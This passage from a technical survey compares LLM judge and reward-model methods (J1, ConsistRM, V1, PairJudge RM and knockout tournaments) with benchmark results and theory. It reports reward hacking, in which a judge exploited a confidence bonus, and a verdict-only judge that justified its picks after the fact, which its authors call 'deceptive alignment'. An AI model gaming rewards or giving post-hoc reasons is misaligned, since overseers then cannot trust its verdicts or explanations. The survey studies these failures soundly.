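| RM-R1 | Copied reasoning traces | Labelled preferences |
| J1 | None | 22,000 synthetic pairs |

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge, also called J1, without human preference labels. For 17,000 everyday requests, a language model altered the request and answered the altered version, which gave a fluent answer to slightly the wrong question. This answer was paired with a good answer to the original request. Another 5,000 pairs came from MATH, with a solution that reached the wrong result as the worse answer. The method turns any request into a judging task with a known right verdict, although for the everyday requests the label assumes that the answer to the altered request is worse.

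On PPE as a whole, which covers human preferences as well as correct answers, J1 with 70 billion parameters scored 69.6%. DeepSeek-GRM, with 27 billion, scored 62.2%, or 65.2% with 32 runs per judgment and a second reward model to help combine them. The models differ in size, so the gap can't be attributed to the data. DeepSeek's own Bradley-Terry model, which also has 27 billion parameters, is a more informative comparison. It learned from 237,000 pairs and scored 67.5% without writing any reasoning. On RewardBench, RM-R1's 32-billion-parameter version scored 90.9% and DeepSeek-GRM 86.0%. RRM-32B, built on the same DeepSeek model as RM-R1, scored 91.2%, almost the same as RM-R1.

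J1 can also be compared directly with EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained with DPO instead of reinforcement learning. Both learned from the same 22,000 pairs, but EvalPlanner went through two rounds of DPO on rationales collected beforehand. On PPE, J1 scored 59.8% to EvalPlanner's 54.1% at 8 billion parameters, and 69.6% to 67.9% at 70 billion. The smaller EvalPlanner did slightly worse than the same-sized Llama model with no training as a judge (55.5%). On RewardBench, however, the larger EvalPlanner was half a point ahead of J1.

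Judges that compare two answers often have a position bias, meaning their verdict depends on which answer comes first. In one version of J1, Whitehouse and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders and gave a reward of 1 only if it was right both times. A judge that always picks the first answer never earns this reward, and one that guesses at random earns it a quarter of the time, compared with half the time if each pair is shown in only one order. On PPE's correctness questions, the share of pairs that the 8-billion-parameter judge got right in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%. Its accuracy in a single order hardly changed (59.2% before, 58.4% after), so the judge became more consistent without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

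The same pairs can train a judge that scores one answer at a time. Whitehouse and colleagues had the model score the two answers separately from 0 to 10 and rewarded it when the better one got the higher score. This pointwise judge can't have a position bias, but it can give both answers the same score. At 8 billion parameters, it ranked 53.8% of the pairs correctly and tied on 9.4%. Breaking ties with a coin toss would make the judge right about 58.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the pairwise judge when it sees each pair in only one order.

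### Learning from the judge's own verdicts

Liang and colleagues replace the known label with an estimate from the judge's own verdicts. Write −1 for a verdict in favour of the first answer and +1 for the second. Each time a pair comes up in training, the judge gives eight verdicts, and the estimated label is

label = sign of (mean of the eight current verdicts + mean of the earlier labels for this pair)

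Suppose three of the eight verdicts favour the second answer, for a mean of −0.25, while the earlier labels average 0.5. The sum is 0.25, so the label is +1 and the second answer counts as better, even though most of the current verdicts favour the first. Rationales that agree with the label receive a reward of +1, and the others receive −1. If the sum is zero, every rationale receives 0. Including the earlier labels keeps a temporary swing in the judge's verdicts from reinforcing itself.

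Rationales that reach the estimated label get a small bonus of 0.1 if their critiques are the most similar in meaning to the others in the group. This assumes that a criticism the judge makes repeatedly is more reliable than one it makes once. Output in the wrong format loses 5 points.

Averaged over five benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 70.9% before training, 72.5% after reinforcement learning with human labels, and 73.5% with ConsistRM, which uses estimated labels. The bonus accounts for ConsistRM's advantage over human labels. Without it, ConsistRM scored 72.2%, about the same as training with human labels. Without the memory of earlier labels, it scored 70.4%, slightly worse than the untrained model. During training, the share of estimated labels that were correct rose from 80% to 91.5%.

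Liang and colleagues describe the method as free of human annotation. This is true of the rewards, but they used human labels to choose the training data. They started from the human-labelled HelpSteer3 collection and removed every pair on which the untrained model agreed with the human label in all eight attempts.

They also report a case of reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward by exploiting flaws in how it is scored. When they replaced the similarity bonus with one for confidence, measured by the probabilities the judge gave to its own tokens, a 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 65.4% on two benchmarks, compared with 68.2% for the standard method. They think the judge learned to write confident but mistaken tokens and its outputs became more alike.

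The confidence bonus lowered the judge's average score, which was 66.7% without any bonus. It is less certain whether this was reward hacking. Almost all of the loss was on one benchmark, JudgeBench, which counts a verdict only if it is right with the two answers shown in both orders. An extra reward for the critiques least like the others lowered the JudgeBench score by nearly as much, without rewarding confidence.

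### One model that solves and compares

The judges so far learned from answers that other models had written in advance. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, instead train a single model to solve problems and to compare its own solutions. In each step of their method, V1-PairRL, the model writes several programs for a coding problem, tests show which ones work, and the model then judges pairs of these programs. As it gets better at solving, the solutions it learns to judge change too, so it always practises on the kind of mistakes it currently makes. The two tasks share one objective:

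total objective = solving objective + λ × comparing objective

where λ sets the weight of the comparisons. A program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. In a comparison, the model gives each of the two programs a score from 1 to 10, which is then rescaled to a number v between 0 and 1. Let y be 1 for a program that passes the tests and 0 for one that fails. The reward for the comparison is the average of two parts, one for each program:

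part = 1 − |v − y| if |v − y| ≤ 0.2, and 0 otherwise

A score adds to the reward only if it is at least 0.8 for a working program or at most 0.2 for a failing one. If the model gives the working program 0.9 and the failing one 0.1, both parts are 0.9, and so is the reward. If it gives the failing program 0.5 instead, that part is 0 and the reward falls to 0.45.

The threshold is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call the "safe bet" collapse, in which the model gave every program a score near the middle. Without the threshold, scores of 0.5 always earn 0.5, whichever program works. A model that can't tell working programs from broken ones would earn the same on average by guessing, but would risk being badly wrong, so it has little reason to give high or low scores. With the threshold, middling scores earn nothing. Giving every program full marks still earns 0.5 on a pair with one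 working program and 1 on a pair with two, but a model that can tell working programs from broken ones earns up to 1 on either pair.

In the other collapse, the model could drift into writing empty or obviously broken programs when training included pairs of two failing programs. These programs got no reward as solutions, but they were very easy to judge, and the model could get almost the full comparison reward by scoring both near 0. Singh and colleagues stopped this by using only pairs with at least one working program. A model that writes only empty solutions then has no pairs to judge, so it gets no comparison reward either.

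The experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained on 24,000 programming problems. On LiveCodeBench-v5, a set of 279 newer problems, V1-PairRL reached 53.9% when choosing among 16 candidates. A model trained the same way but with pointwise judgments reached 47.4%, which is 6.5 percentage points lower, or about 18 problems. The lead was similar on LiveCodeBench-v6 (6.8 points) and CodeContests (7.3 points).

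The two models in this comparison differed in how they chose answers as well as in how they were trained. V1-PairRL used V1-Infer, a tournament procedure, with 32 comparisons per problem, while the other model scored each candidate alone. Singh and colleagues also trained a model only to solve problems and had it choose answers with V1-Infer. V1-PairRL led that model by just 3.6 points on one version of LiveCodeBench. With a single attempt and no selection, its lead was already 2.9 and 2.7 points on the two versions, so most of the advantage there seems to come from writing better solutions. This is still notable because V1-PairRL used half of its training samples for comparisons and had only four attempts at each problem, while the model trained only to solve problems had eight.

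Training the model to compare its own current solutions also helped. It did worse on all three benchmarks when it learned from comparing solutions it had written before training began.

### Right verdicts from faulty reasoning

None of these rewards depends on how the judge reached its verdict, so like the plain filter they can reinforce lucky guesses. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge wrote that both were factually correct and preferred the first for its structure. The human annotator also preferred the first, but did so because the second contained historical errors that the judge had missed.

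The same paper measures how often this happens on HelpSteer3, where annotators explained their preferences. A right verdict counted as faulty if the judge's critique didn't match the main points of the human explanation. By this measure, 44% of the right verdicts from the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 were faulty, as were 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. When models solved mathematics problems, by contrast, right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare. The HelpSteer3 rates probably overstate the problem a little, since a judge can have a good reason that the annotator didn't mention. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the critiques with the explanations, and it agreed with hand labels on about 92% of a sample of 49 critiques.

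HelpSteer3 consists mostly of general requests, so the rates may not apply to judging whether a solution is correct. Comparison accuracy gives a rough estimate for that case if we assume that a judge either identifies the right answer or guesses at random. Correct guesses would then be as common as wrong verdicts. RRM-32B was wrong on 5.7% of the MATH pairs, so about 6% of its right verdicts there would be lucky guesses. On GPQA it was wrong on 32.6%, so nearly half of its right verdicts would be lucky guesses. Under this assumption, the reward is least informative on hard problems, where a judge has the most room to improve.

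Rewarding a judge only for its verdicts can also make its reasons worse. Wang and colleagues split human explanations into separate points, had judges list their own reasons, and used another language model to match the two lists. In one case, the task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the answer that the human expert preferred. o3 checked the lengths and noted that the other answer never named the product, and it matched three of the expert's four points. o3-mini praised the emoji and the answer's description of its own ads as under 100 characters, and it matched none of the expert's points.

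They then trained judges with two rewards. One depended only on the verdict. The other multiplied the verdict reward by a measure of how well the judge's reasons matched the human reasons, so a right verdict with no matching reason received no reward.

| | Before training | Verdict rewarded | Verdict and reasons rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human points matched, HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
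| Human points matched, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

After the judge was trained on verdicts alone, most of the reasons it gave praised one answer without mentioning the other. Wang and colleagues think it often picked a winner first and justified the choice afterwards. They call this "deceptive alignment", by which they mean only that a verdict is right for the wrong reasons. The term usually means that a model pretends to share its trainers' goals.

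Both judges chose the right answer about equally often during training, but the one also rewarded for its reasons did better on new tests. For a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, rewarding reasons as well as verdicts raised accuracy from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench and from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small errors and isn't swayed by style. When the judges supplied the rewards for training another model, that model scored 69.1% on creative writing with the judge rewarded for both and 62.0% with the judge rewarded only for verdicts. The reward still has to include the verdict, because a judge rewarded only for its reasons began to give verdicts that contradicted them.

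This remedy needs people to explain their preferences, which brings back some of the work that reinforcement learning had removed. Having a language model check the rationales without a human explanation is much less reliable. In the test on 49 critiques, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 73% correctly without one, and the smaller GPT-5 mini only 49%. The paper's alternative is to train a second reward model on the critiques with human explanations, use it to predict the reward for the rest, and keep updating it as the judge's writing changes. Judges trained this way did about as well as judges trained with human explanations for all the data.

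## Judging two solutions at once and running a knockout

Researchers used knockout tournaments to choose answers before the Reward Reasoning Models of 2025. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, used one for general requests, an idea they credit to two papers from 2023. They trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model, both to answer requests and to compare answers. As a judge, the model names the better of two responses with a single token, A or B, and can add a rationale afterwards. It judges each pair in both orders, and the average result decides the match, which limits position bias.

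On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of an older OpenAI model, choosing among 16 responses raised the win rate from 80.0% to 88.4%. A version trained without rationales gained less (80.8% to 84.5%). On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of 10, the score of the version trained with rationales barely changed (6.12 to 6.14). GPT-4 had also rated the responses used for training, which may have inflated the AlpacaEval gain.

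*PairJudge RM* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) extends the knockout to mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Its judge reasons before giving a verdict and labels each solution correct or incorrect instead of naming a winner.

### Two solutions, two labels

PairJudge RM reads a problem and two candidate solutions, writes a rationale that covers both, and gives two labels:

c₁, c₂ = PairJudge(problem, solution 1, solution 2)

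Each label is 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. This judge can label both solutions correct or both incorrect, whereas the Reward Reasoning Models described earlier must always pick a winner.

The prompt instructs the judge to extract the two final answers first. If they differ, the judge may accept at most one solution. It then checks each solution step by step, and the prompt advises it to recalculate the key parts and compare similar steps in the two solutions. For each step, the judge must set out the evidence before giving a conclusion, so it may not begin with a phrase such as "This step is incorrect because". This rule is meant to stop the judge from deciding early and then justifying the decision.

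Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid numerical scores, which they consider arbitrary and inconsistent. In their example, a regular hexagon is made of six equilateral triangles, each with a perimeter of 21 inches, and the task is to find the hexagon's perimeter. Two solutions reached the right answer, 42, by almost the same steps. A generative reward model that scored them separately gave one 0.0006 and the other 0.9999, while PairJudge RM labelled both correct. One example can't show how common such contradictions are. If each score came from a single rationale, averaging the scores from several rationales might also have narrowed the gap.

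### Collecting the training comparisons

The training problems come from NuminaMath, a collection of about 860,000 problems ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. Liu and colleagues removed multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, where a solution can be right by luck, and proofs, which are hard to check automatically. They also removed problems with garbled text or missing answers. About 426,000 problems were left, two-thirds of them from two collections of synthetic problems. Only 289 of the 4,070 problems from the American AMC and AIME contests remained, because most AMC problems are multiple-choice.

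Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then wrote 24 solutions to each problem, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, judged them in knockout tournaments. The judge being trained will later be used in tournaments, so its training examples should include the kinds of pairs that occur in them. Random pairing would produce too few pairs like those in late rounds, where both solutions have already won at least one match.

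Gemini made about 2.2 million comparisons in 343,000 tournaments, an average of between six and seven per tournament. A full knockout of 24 candidates could take 23 comparisons, but many ended early because the remaining solutions agreed or because Gemini had rejected both solutions in a match. Gemini's labels for both solutions were right in about 1.3 million comparisons, and Liu and colleagues kept 432,000 of these as the training set, PairJudge-432K. The Gemini calls cost about $2,000.

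Keeping only comparisons in which both labels are right still lets lucky guesses through, as the same filter does when a judge gives a single verdict. When two solutions have different answers, there are three possible verdicts (the first is right, the second is right, or neither is), so a random guess succeeds a third of the time, compared with half the time for a single verdict. But Gemini got both labels right in only 59% of comparisons. If it either worked out the verdict properly or guessed evenly among the three, about a third of the comparisons that passed the filter would be lucky guesses. GenRM's developers had used a reference solution to reduce this problem, but the published prompt has no place for one.

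The judge is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. It learned to imitate Gemini's rationales and labels, without reinforcement learning, in eight passes over the data. Training took about a day on eight H100 processors.

### The knockout rule

The tournament runs as follows:

1. Put candidates with the same final answer in one group.
2. Pair each candidate with one from a different group, as far as possible.
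3. Have the judge label both solutions in each pair. If it labels only one correct, that one advances. If it labels both correct, one advances at random. If it labels both incorrect, both drop out.
4. Repeat with the candidates that remain, and stop when only one is left or when all of them have the same answer.

Every match removes at least one candidate, so N candidates never need more than N − 1 matches.

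Pairing solutions from different groups makes each comparison more useful. A match between a solution that ends in 42 and one that ends in 126 tests the two answers against each other and gives the judge a disagreement to investigate. If the solutions first differ at the third step, at least one of them contains an error at or after that step. When both solutions end in 42, the match doesn't test that answer against any other, and 42 stays in the tournament with one fewer candidate unless the judge rejects both.

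Grouping depends on recognising equal answers, as majority voting does. If a program fails to match two forms of the same answer, two correct solutions can meet, and the judge may rightly accept both. Otherwise, accepting both is a mistake, because the problem has only one correct answer. The random choice in step 3 therefore mostly decides matches in which the judge has contradicted itself. For proofs or essays, each candidate would form its own group, and the format would become an ordinary knockout.

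### A bracket of eight

Suppose a generator writes eight solutions to the hexagon problem. A, B and C correctly find that each side is 7 inches and answer 42. D, E and F multiply the triangle's whole perimeter by six and answer 126. G counts the six inner edges as well as the six outer ones and answers 84, and H repeats the triangle's perimeter, 21. Majority voting would end in a tie between 42 and 126. The knockout might go like this:

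| Round | Match | Judge's labels | Advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (42) against D (126) | Correct, incorrect | A |
| 1 | B (42) against E (126) | Correct, correct | E, at random |
| 1 | C (42) against G (84) | Correct, incorrect | C |
| 1 | F (126) against H (21) | Incorrect, incorrect | Neither |
| 2 | A (42) against E (126) | Correct, incorrect | A |

The judge makes one mistake. It accepts both B and E, and the random choice between them eliminates B, which is correct. The match between F and H eliminates both, as both are wrong, leaving three candidates for the second round. A then beats E, and C advances because it has no opponent. A and C both answer 42, so the tournament ends after five matches instead of the possible seven.

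The right answer stayed in the tournament despite the mistake because three candidates shared it. If B had been the only one to answer 42, the same mistake would have eliminated the right answer. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes this weakness of single elimination, in which a strong candidate can go out early after a difficult match, but reports that it rarely mattered in practice. In the paper's method, several verifiers compare the two solutions in each match, each looking at a different aspect, and the majority decides, so one verifier's error is less likely to eliminate a correct solution.

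### Empty pools and odd numbers

The rule as printed can eliminate every candidate. If the judge had rejected both C and G in the first round, only A and E would have been left. If it had then rejected both of them, the tournament would have had nothing to return. Liu and colleagues don't specify what to do then.

An empty pool does no harm when every candidate is wrong, since any choice would be wrong too. A perfect judge given eight wrong solutions with eight different answers would empty the pool in the first round. This could even be a useful warning that the generator has failed, which neither a forced choice nor a vote provides. But an empty pool is a problem when the judge has mistakenly rejected a correct solution, so anyone using the method needs a fallback, such as a vote among the candidates that entered the last round.

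Liu and colleagues don't discuss odd numbers either, but their algorithm takes only paired candidates out of the pool, so a candidate without an opponent stays for the next round, as C did. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025), which uses a similar format to evaluate general responses, states this rule explicitly. Its judge scores both responses, and one always advances, so the pool can't empty. If the scores tie, the second response advances.

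Under PairJudge RM's rule, a candidate can win without being checked. If three candidates with different answers remain, and the judge compares two of them and rejects both, the third wins regardless of its quality.

Letting candidates advance when they have no opponent also favors common answers. Suppose one of eight candidates is right and the other seven share a wrong answer. Each round can have only one match, because the seven can't play one another. The right candidate has to beat all seven, while in an ordinary bracket it would need to win only three matches. If it wins each match with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it wins the tournament 48% of the time instead of 73%. The same advantage helps when the common answer is right, because a lone wrong candidate then has to win seven matches. Grouping by answer makes the knockout behave partly like a vote, although the judge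 can still overturn the majority.

### Results against scoring and voting

Liu and colleagues tested the judge on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and on OlympiadBench, a set of harder problems from mathematical olympiads. Three models wrote the candidates: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose solutions also appear in the training data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. For comparison, three outcome reward models and four process reward models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, scored the same candidates individually. These are the average accuracies over the three generators and pools of 16, 32 and 64 candidates:

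| Rule for choosing | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate, no selection | 58.3% | 24.6% |
| Highest score, best of the seven reward models | 66.3% | 30.0% |
| Majority voting | 69.4% | 32.8% |
| PairJudge RM with knockout | 73.0% | 33.9% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the lead over the best reward model, which is 6.7 points on MATH-500 and 3.9 on OlympiadBench. But majority voting was a stronger baseline than any of the reward models and takes almost no compute. The lead over voting is 3.6 points on MATH-500 and 1.1 on OlympiadBench.

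The reward models also gained little or nothing from larger pools. On MATH-500, with candidates from the small Llama model, the accuracy of EurusRM-7B (the best of the reward models on OlympiadBench) fell from 55.2% with 16 candidates to 53.4% with 64, while the accuracy of PairJudge RM rose from 61.0% to 65.6%.

The detailed results for pools of 16, 32 and 64 show where the knockout beat voting and where it didn't:

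| Test and generator | One candidate | Majority voting | PairJudge RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Llama 8B | 42.0% | 57.0 / 58.8 / 58.8% | 61.0 / 64.6 / 65.6% |
| MATH-500, Qwen 7B | 73.6% | 77.4 / 77.6 / 78.0% | 80.2 / 79.8 / 80.4% |
| MATH-500, Llama 70B | 59.2% | 70.2 / 72.8 / 73.6% | 72.2 / 75.6 / 77.4% |
| OlympiadBench, Llama 8B | 12.3% | 20.3 / 22.4 / 23.3% | 22.7 / 24.9 / 25.5% |
| OlympiadBench, Qwen 7B | 35.7% | 40.0 / 40.7 / 39.9% | 41.9 / 40.2 / 41.2% |
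| OlympiadBench, Llama 70B | 25.9% | 35.6 / 35.9 / 36.7% | 33.9 / 36.7 / 37.8% |

Liu and colleagues write that their method consistently beat all the baselines, including voting, but voting scored higher in two of the 18 cases. Both were on OlympiadBench, where voting scored 40.7% to their method's 40.2% for Qwen with 32 candidates, and 35.6% to 33.9% for the large Llama model with 16. Averaged over the three pool sizes, the two methods scored almost the same for the large Llama model on that test.

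On both tests, the lead over voting was largest for the small Llama model, averaging 5.5 points on MATH-500 and 2.4 on OlympiadBench. The judge had trained on that model's solutions, which may have made it better at spotting their mistakes. But the small model also had the lowest accuracy, which left the most room for improvement, so the results fit either explanation.

Liu and colleagues measured the difficulty of each MATH-500 problem by the share of 64 candidate solutions that got it wrong. On the harder half, PairJudge RM improved on one outcome reward model and one process reward model by 40% to 60%. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20% to 30% would count as a 50% improvement. On the easiest quarter, PairJudge RM had no consistent lead. The comparison does not include majority voting.

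### The same training, one solution at a time

The reward models in those tests differed from PairJudge RM in their training data as well as in how they judged. To isolate the effect of seeing two solutions together, Liu and colleagues trained a new pairwise judge and a pointwise one, which they call a critic, using the same amount of compute for each. Both learned from the small Llama model's solutions to the same MATH training problems. Each pairwise example contains two solutions, so the critic got twice as many examples.

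They first tested how well each judge labelled solutions correct or incorrect, using 8,000 solutions written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The pairwise judge received these as 4,000 pairs, and the two solutions in each pair had different answers.

| Judge | MATH | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise critic | 67.7% | 56.9% | 62.3% |
| Pairwise judge | 70.4% | 64.2% | 67.3% |

The pairwise judge did better, especially on the harder problems, but it also had more information. The two answers in each pair always differed, so at most one solution could be right, and the prompt included this fact. The critic evaluated each solution alone, without that information. The advantage is fair in a tournament, where the same constraint applies, but the five-point gap may not come from better reasoning about each solution.

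Neither judge was very accurate. At least half of the solutions must have been wrong, so if each solution counted separately, a judge that rejected everything would have scored at least 50%. Without knowing the exact share of wrong solutions, we can't tell how far the critic's 56.9% on OlympiadBench was above the score from rejecting everything.

The second test was best-of-N on MATH-500, again with Qwen's solutions. Liu and colleagues used the critic in two ways. In one, they removed the candidates it judged incorrect and took a majority vote among the rest. In the other, they returned the candidate for which the critic gave the highest probability to the word "correct", as in GenRM. The figures below for the two judges come from a chart, with its lines matched to the methods by their order in the legend. The figures for plain voting come from the main experiment.

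| Rule for choosing | 16 candidates | 32 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority voting | 77.4% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Critic, highest probability | 78.6% | 77.8% | 76.4% |
| Critic, then majority voting | 77.6% | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| Pairwise judge with knockout | 78.3% | 78.9% | 79.2% |

Although the gap in labelling accuracy was five points, the knockout beat the critic with voting by 0.6 or 0.7 points, or three to four problems out of 500. With 16 candidates, the critic's probability score did slightly better than the knockout, but the score's accuracy then fell as the pool grew, much as it did for Cobbe and colleagues' verifier.

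Voting probably explains much of the narrowing. If ten candidates reach the right answer and the critic wrongly rejects four of them, the other six can still win the vote, so errors on single solutions matter less than in the labelling test. Qwen also solved nearly three-quarters of these problems on the first attempt, which left few where a better judge could improve the result. The same experiment on OlympiadBench, where the gap in labelling was larger, would have been a harder test for the critic.

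In this comparison, using the full training set raised scores more than the choice of format did. The main PairJudge RM, trained on the 432,000 comparisons, scored 80.2%, 79.8% and 80.4% on the same test, 0.9 to 1.9 points above the pairwise judge trained only on MATH problems.

### A later test with stronger generators

The generators and judge in these experiments date from 2024. *Joint Consistency* (Yao, Gastpar and colleagues, 2026) tested the knockout on newer solutions from MathArena, which collects many models' attempts at recent competitions. The judge was GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with no special training for the task. It gave the probability that one solution was better than the other, whereas PairJudge RM labels each solution. The experiment therefore tests the tournament format and provides little evidence about PairJudge RM itself.

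The tests used four competitions from 2025, with 30 questions each, and three sizes of candidate pool per competition. The knockout beat direct best-of-N scoring by the same judge in all 12 cases and majority voting in eight. With the largest pools, it beat voting on all four competitions. On the February round of HMMT, a contest for high-school students run by Harvard and MIT students, the knockout's accuracy rose from 90.7% with the smallest pool to 96.0% with the largest, while voting went from 92.7% to 94.0%. One question is worth 3.3 points, so these differences are small, although each figure averages ten random draws of the candidates.

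The results were much worse when the candidates came only from the weakest models. Yao and colleagues took the lowest-ranked models on the AIME contest, in groups of 3 to 30, and sampled half of their solutions. Averaged over the six groups, the knockout was right 45.8% of the time, compared with 50.3% for majority voting and 52.1% for direct scoring. With the three weakest models, the knockout scored 9.3%, below the 11.2% expected from picking a candidate at random. With the 30 weakest, it matched voting at 83.6%.

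PairJudge RM had done well with a similarly weak generator. The small Llama model solved 12.3% of OlympiadBench on one attempt, and the knockout raised this to between 22.7% and 25.5%, beating voting at every pool size. PairJudge RM had been trained on that model's solutions and could reject both candidates in a match, while GPT-OSS-20B had no such training and compared solutions from a mixture of models. It is unclear which of these differences mattered.

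One question from the November round of HMMT shows how the knockout can fail even when strong models write the candidates. The right answer was 254, and only one of six solutions, written by GPT-5 mini, reached it. That solution lost in the second round to one that answered 128, because the judge gave it a 0.4 probability of being the better of the two. The tournament returned 2. Majority voting would have chosen 128, which two solutions shared, and direct scoring would have chosen 0, from the only solution the judge had rated certain to be correct.

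## When a knockout tournament finds a correct answer

A knockout tournament can pick a correct answer more or less often than random choice would. Chen and colleagues at Alibaba proved when a knockout is sure to help, in a paper posted in 2024 and published at NeurIPS in 2025.

In this tournament, a generator writes N candidates, which are paired at random. A judge, which can be the same model as the generator, compares each pair K times. The candidate with more votes advances, and ties are broken at random. Unlike PairJudge RM, this tournament doesn't group candidates by final answer, and one candidate always advances from each match.

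### The two assumptions

The theory covers one problem at a time and assumes two things about it:

1. The generator has some chance p, greater than zero, of writing a correct candidate.
2. When the judge compares any correct candidate with any incorrect one, it prefers the correct one with a probability of at least q, which is greater than 0.5.

Here p is pass@1 and q is the comparison accuracy. The first assumption is weak, but the second is strong because it must hold for every such pair. A single incorrect candidate that usually beats a correct one violates it.

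Neither assumption requires the correct answer to be the most common. In the earlier example, where the generator gives the right answer 45% of the time and one wrong answer 46% of the time, majority voting fails with enough samples. A knockout with a comparison accuracy of only 0.6 would return the right answer about 65% of the time with 16 candidates and 87% with 1,024.

Recent measurements suggest that judges usually beat chance by a wide margin. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, the majority of five verifiers chose the correct solution in 78% to 92% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one, depending on the test and the generator. But a judge with a high average can still do worse than chance on some problems. Suppose that q is 0.9 on three-quarters of the problems and 0.4 on the rest, for an average of 0.775. As the tournaments grow, accuracy approaches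 100% on the first group and zero on the second, so overall accuracy levels off at 75%, whereas it would approach 100% if q were 0.775 on every problem.

The first assumption can matter more in practice. In the same paper, GPT-5.2 wrote 16 candidates for each problem from HMMT, the high-school contest. None of the candidates was correct for 57% of the problems, while for only 1.1% a correct candidate was available but the tournament chose a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many academic fields, the corresponding figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 34.3% and 13.7%. A pool without a correct candidate doesn't prove that p is zero, since a generator that is right 1% of the time would get all 16 candidates wrong about 85% of the time.

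### From one round to the next

Let p be the chance that a candidate entering a round is correct. The winner of a match is correct in two cases. Both candidates may be correct, which has probability p². Or exactly one may be correct, which has probability 2p(1 − p), and the judge then picks it with probability q. If p' is the chance that the winner is correct,

p' = p² + 2q·p(1 − p) = p + (2q − 1)·p(1 − p)

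This equation is exact if q is the same for every pair and N is a power of two. If q is only a minimum, p' is at least the value the equation gives. The two candidates in a match come from separate parts of the bracket, so whether one is correct is independent of whether the other is.

The factor p(1 − p) is half the probability that a match pairs a correct candidate with an incorrect one, and only those matches can change the share of correct candidates. The factor 2q − 1 measures how far the judge is from guessing. At q = 0.5 it is zero, so the share stays the same. At q = 1 the rule becomes 1 − p' = (1 − p)², and four rounds give 1 − (1 − p)^16, which is pass@16.

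With p = 0.2 and 16 candidates, the tournament has four rounds:

| Chance that a candidate is correct | At the start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.7, one vote per match | 20% | 26% | 34% | 43% | 53% |
| q = 0.7, five votes per match | 20% | 31% | 45% | 62% | 78% |
| q = 0.4, one vote per match | 20% | 17% | 14% | 12% | 10% |

In the second row, the majority of five independent votes is right about 84% of the time, so 0.84 replaces 0.7 in the rule. Voting lowers accuracy when the judge is right less than half the time. With q = 0.4, the majority of five is right only 32% of the time, and the chance that the final answer is correct falls from 10% to 4%.

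Adding candidates also helps when q is above 0.5, even with one vote per match. But progress is slow at the end because most matches are then between two correct candidates. Once p is close to 1, each extra round multiplies the chance of failure by about 2 − 2q, which is 0.6 for q = 0.7. Since each extra round requires twice as many candidates, the chance of failure falls as a power of N. Getting from 20% to 99% in this example takes 14 rounds, or 16,384 candidates. Chen and colleagues derive a theorem from this rule using simpler, more cautious estimates, and it guarantees 99% only with about 8 million candidates.

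### More votes as well as more candidates

Increasing the number of votes along with the number of candidates is much more efficient. For this case, the paper gives an upper limit on the chance of failure:

P(failure) ≤ (1 − p)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ · e^(−2K(q − 0.5)²)

The first term is the chance that the pool contains no correct candidate. The second covers failures in the tournament. Its exponential part is an upper bound on the chance that the majority of K independent votes picks the wrong candidate in a match between a correct and an incorrect one. The number of rounds is ⌈log₂ N⌉, which is log₂ N rounded up to a whole number.

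A tournament of 16 has 15 matches, but the formula includes only four chances of error. The proof follows one correct candidate toward the final and, if it loses to another correct candidate, follows the winner instead. Only a wrong verdict in favor of an incorrect candidate can end this path, and the path has at most one match in each of the four rounds.

The limit on the chance of failure is cautious. With p = 0.2, q = 0.7 and 16 candidates, its first term is 0.028. With five votes per match, the second term is 2.7, so the limit is above 1 and guarantees nothing, although the round-by-round rule gives a 78% chance of success. With 55 votes, the second term falls to 0.049, so the chance of success is at least 92%. The round-by-round rule gives 90% with only 11 votes.

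The formula is more useful for showing how the cost grows. If the acceptable chance of failure is δ, it is enough to have

N ≥ (1/p) · ln(2/δ) and K ≥ ln(2⌈log₂ N⌉/δ) / (2(q − 0.5)²)

For a 1% chance of failure in the same example, that means 27 candidates and 87 votes per match, or about 2,300 comparisons in all. The tournament with 16,384 candidates and one vote per match needs seven times as many comparisons, as well as the extra candidates. Halving the judge's lead over chance, from q = 0.7 to q = 0.6, quadruples the votes required per match, to 346.

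Because both numbers grow only with the logarithm of 1/δ, the method could suit long tasks in which every step has to be right. A model that gets each of ten steps right 20% of the time completes the task about once in ten million attempts. A knockout with a 1% chance of failure at each step would raise the chance of completing the task to at least 90%. This works only if the judge can compare the candidates for each step separately and both assumptions hold at every step.

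### Ranking candidates by average win rate

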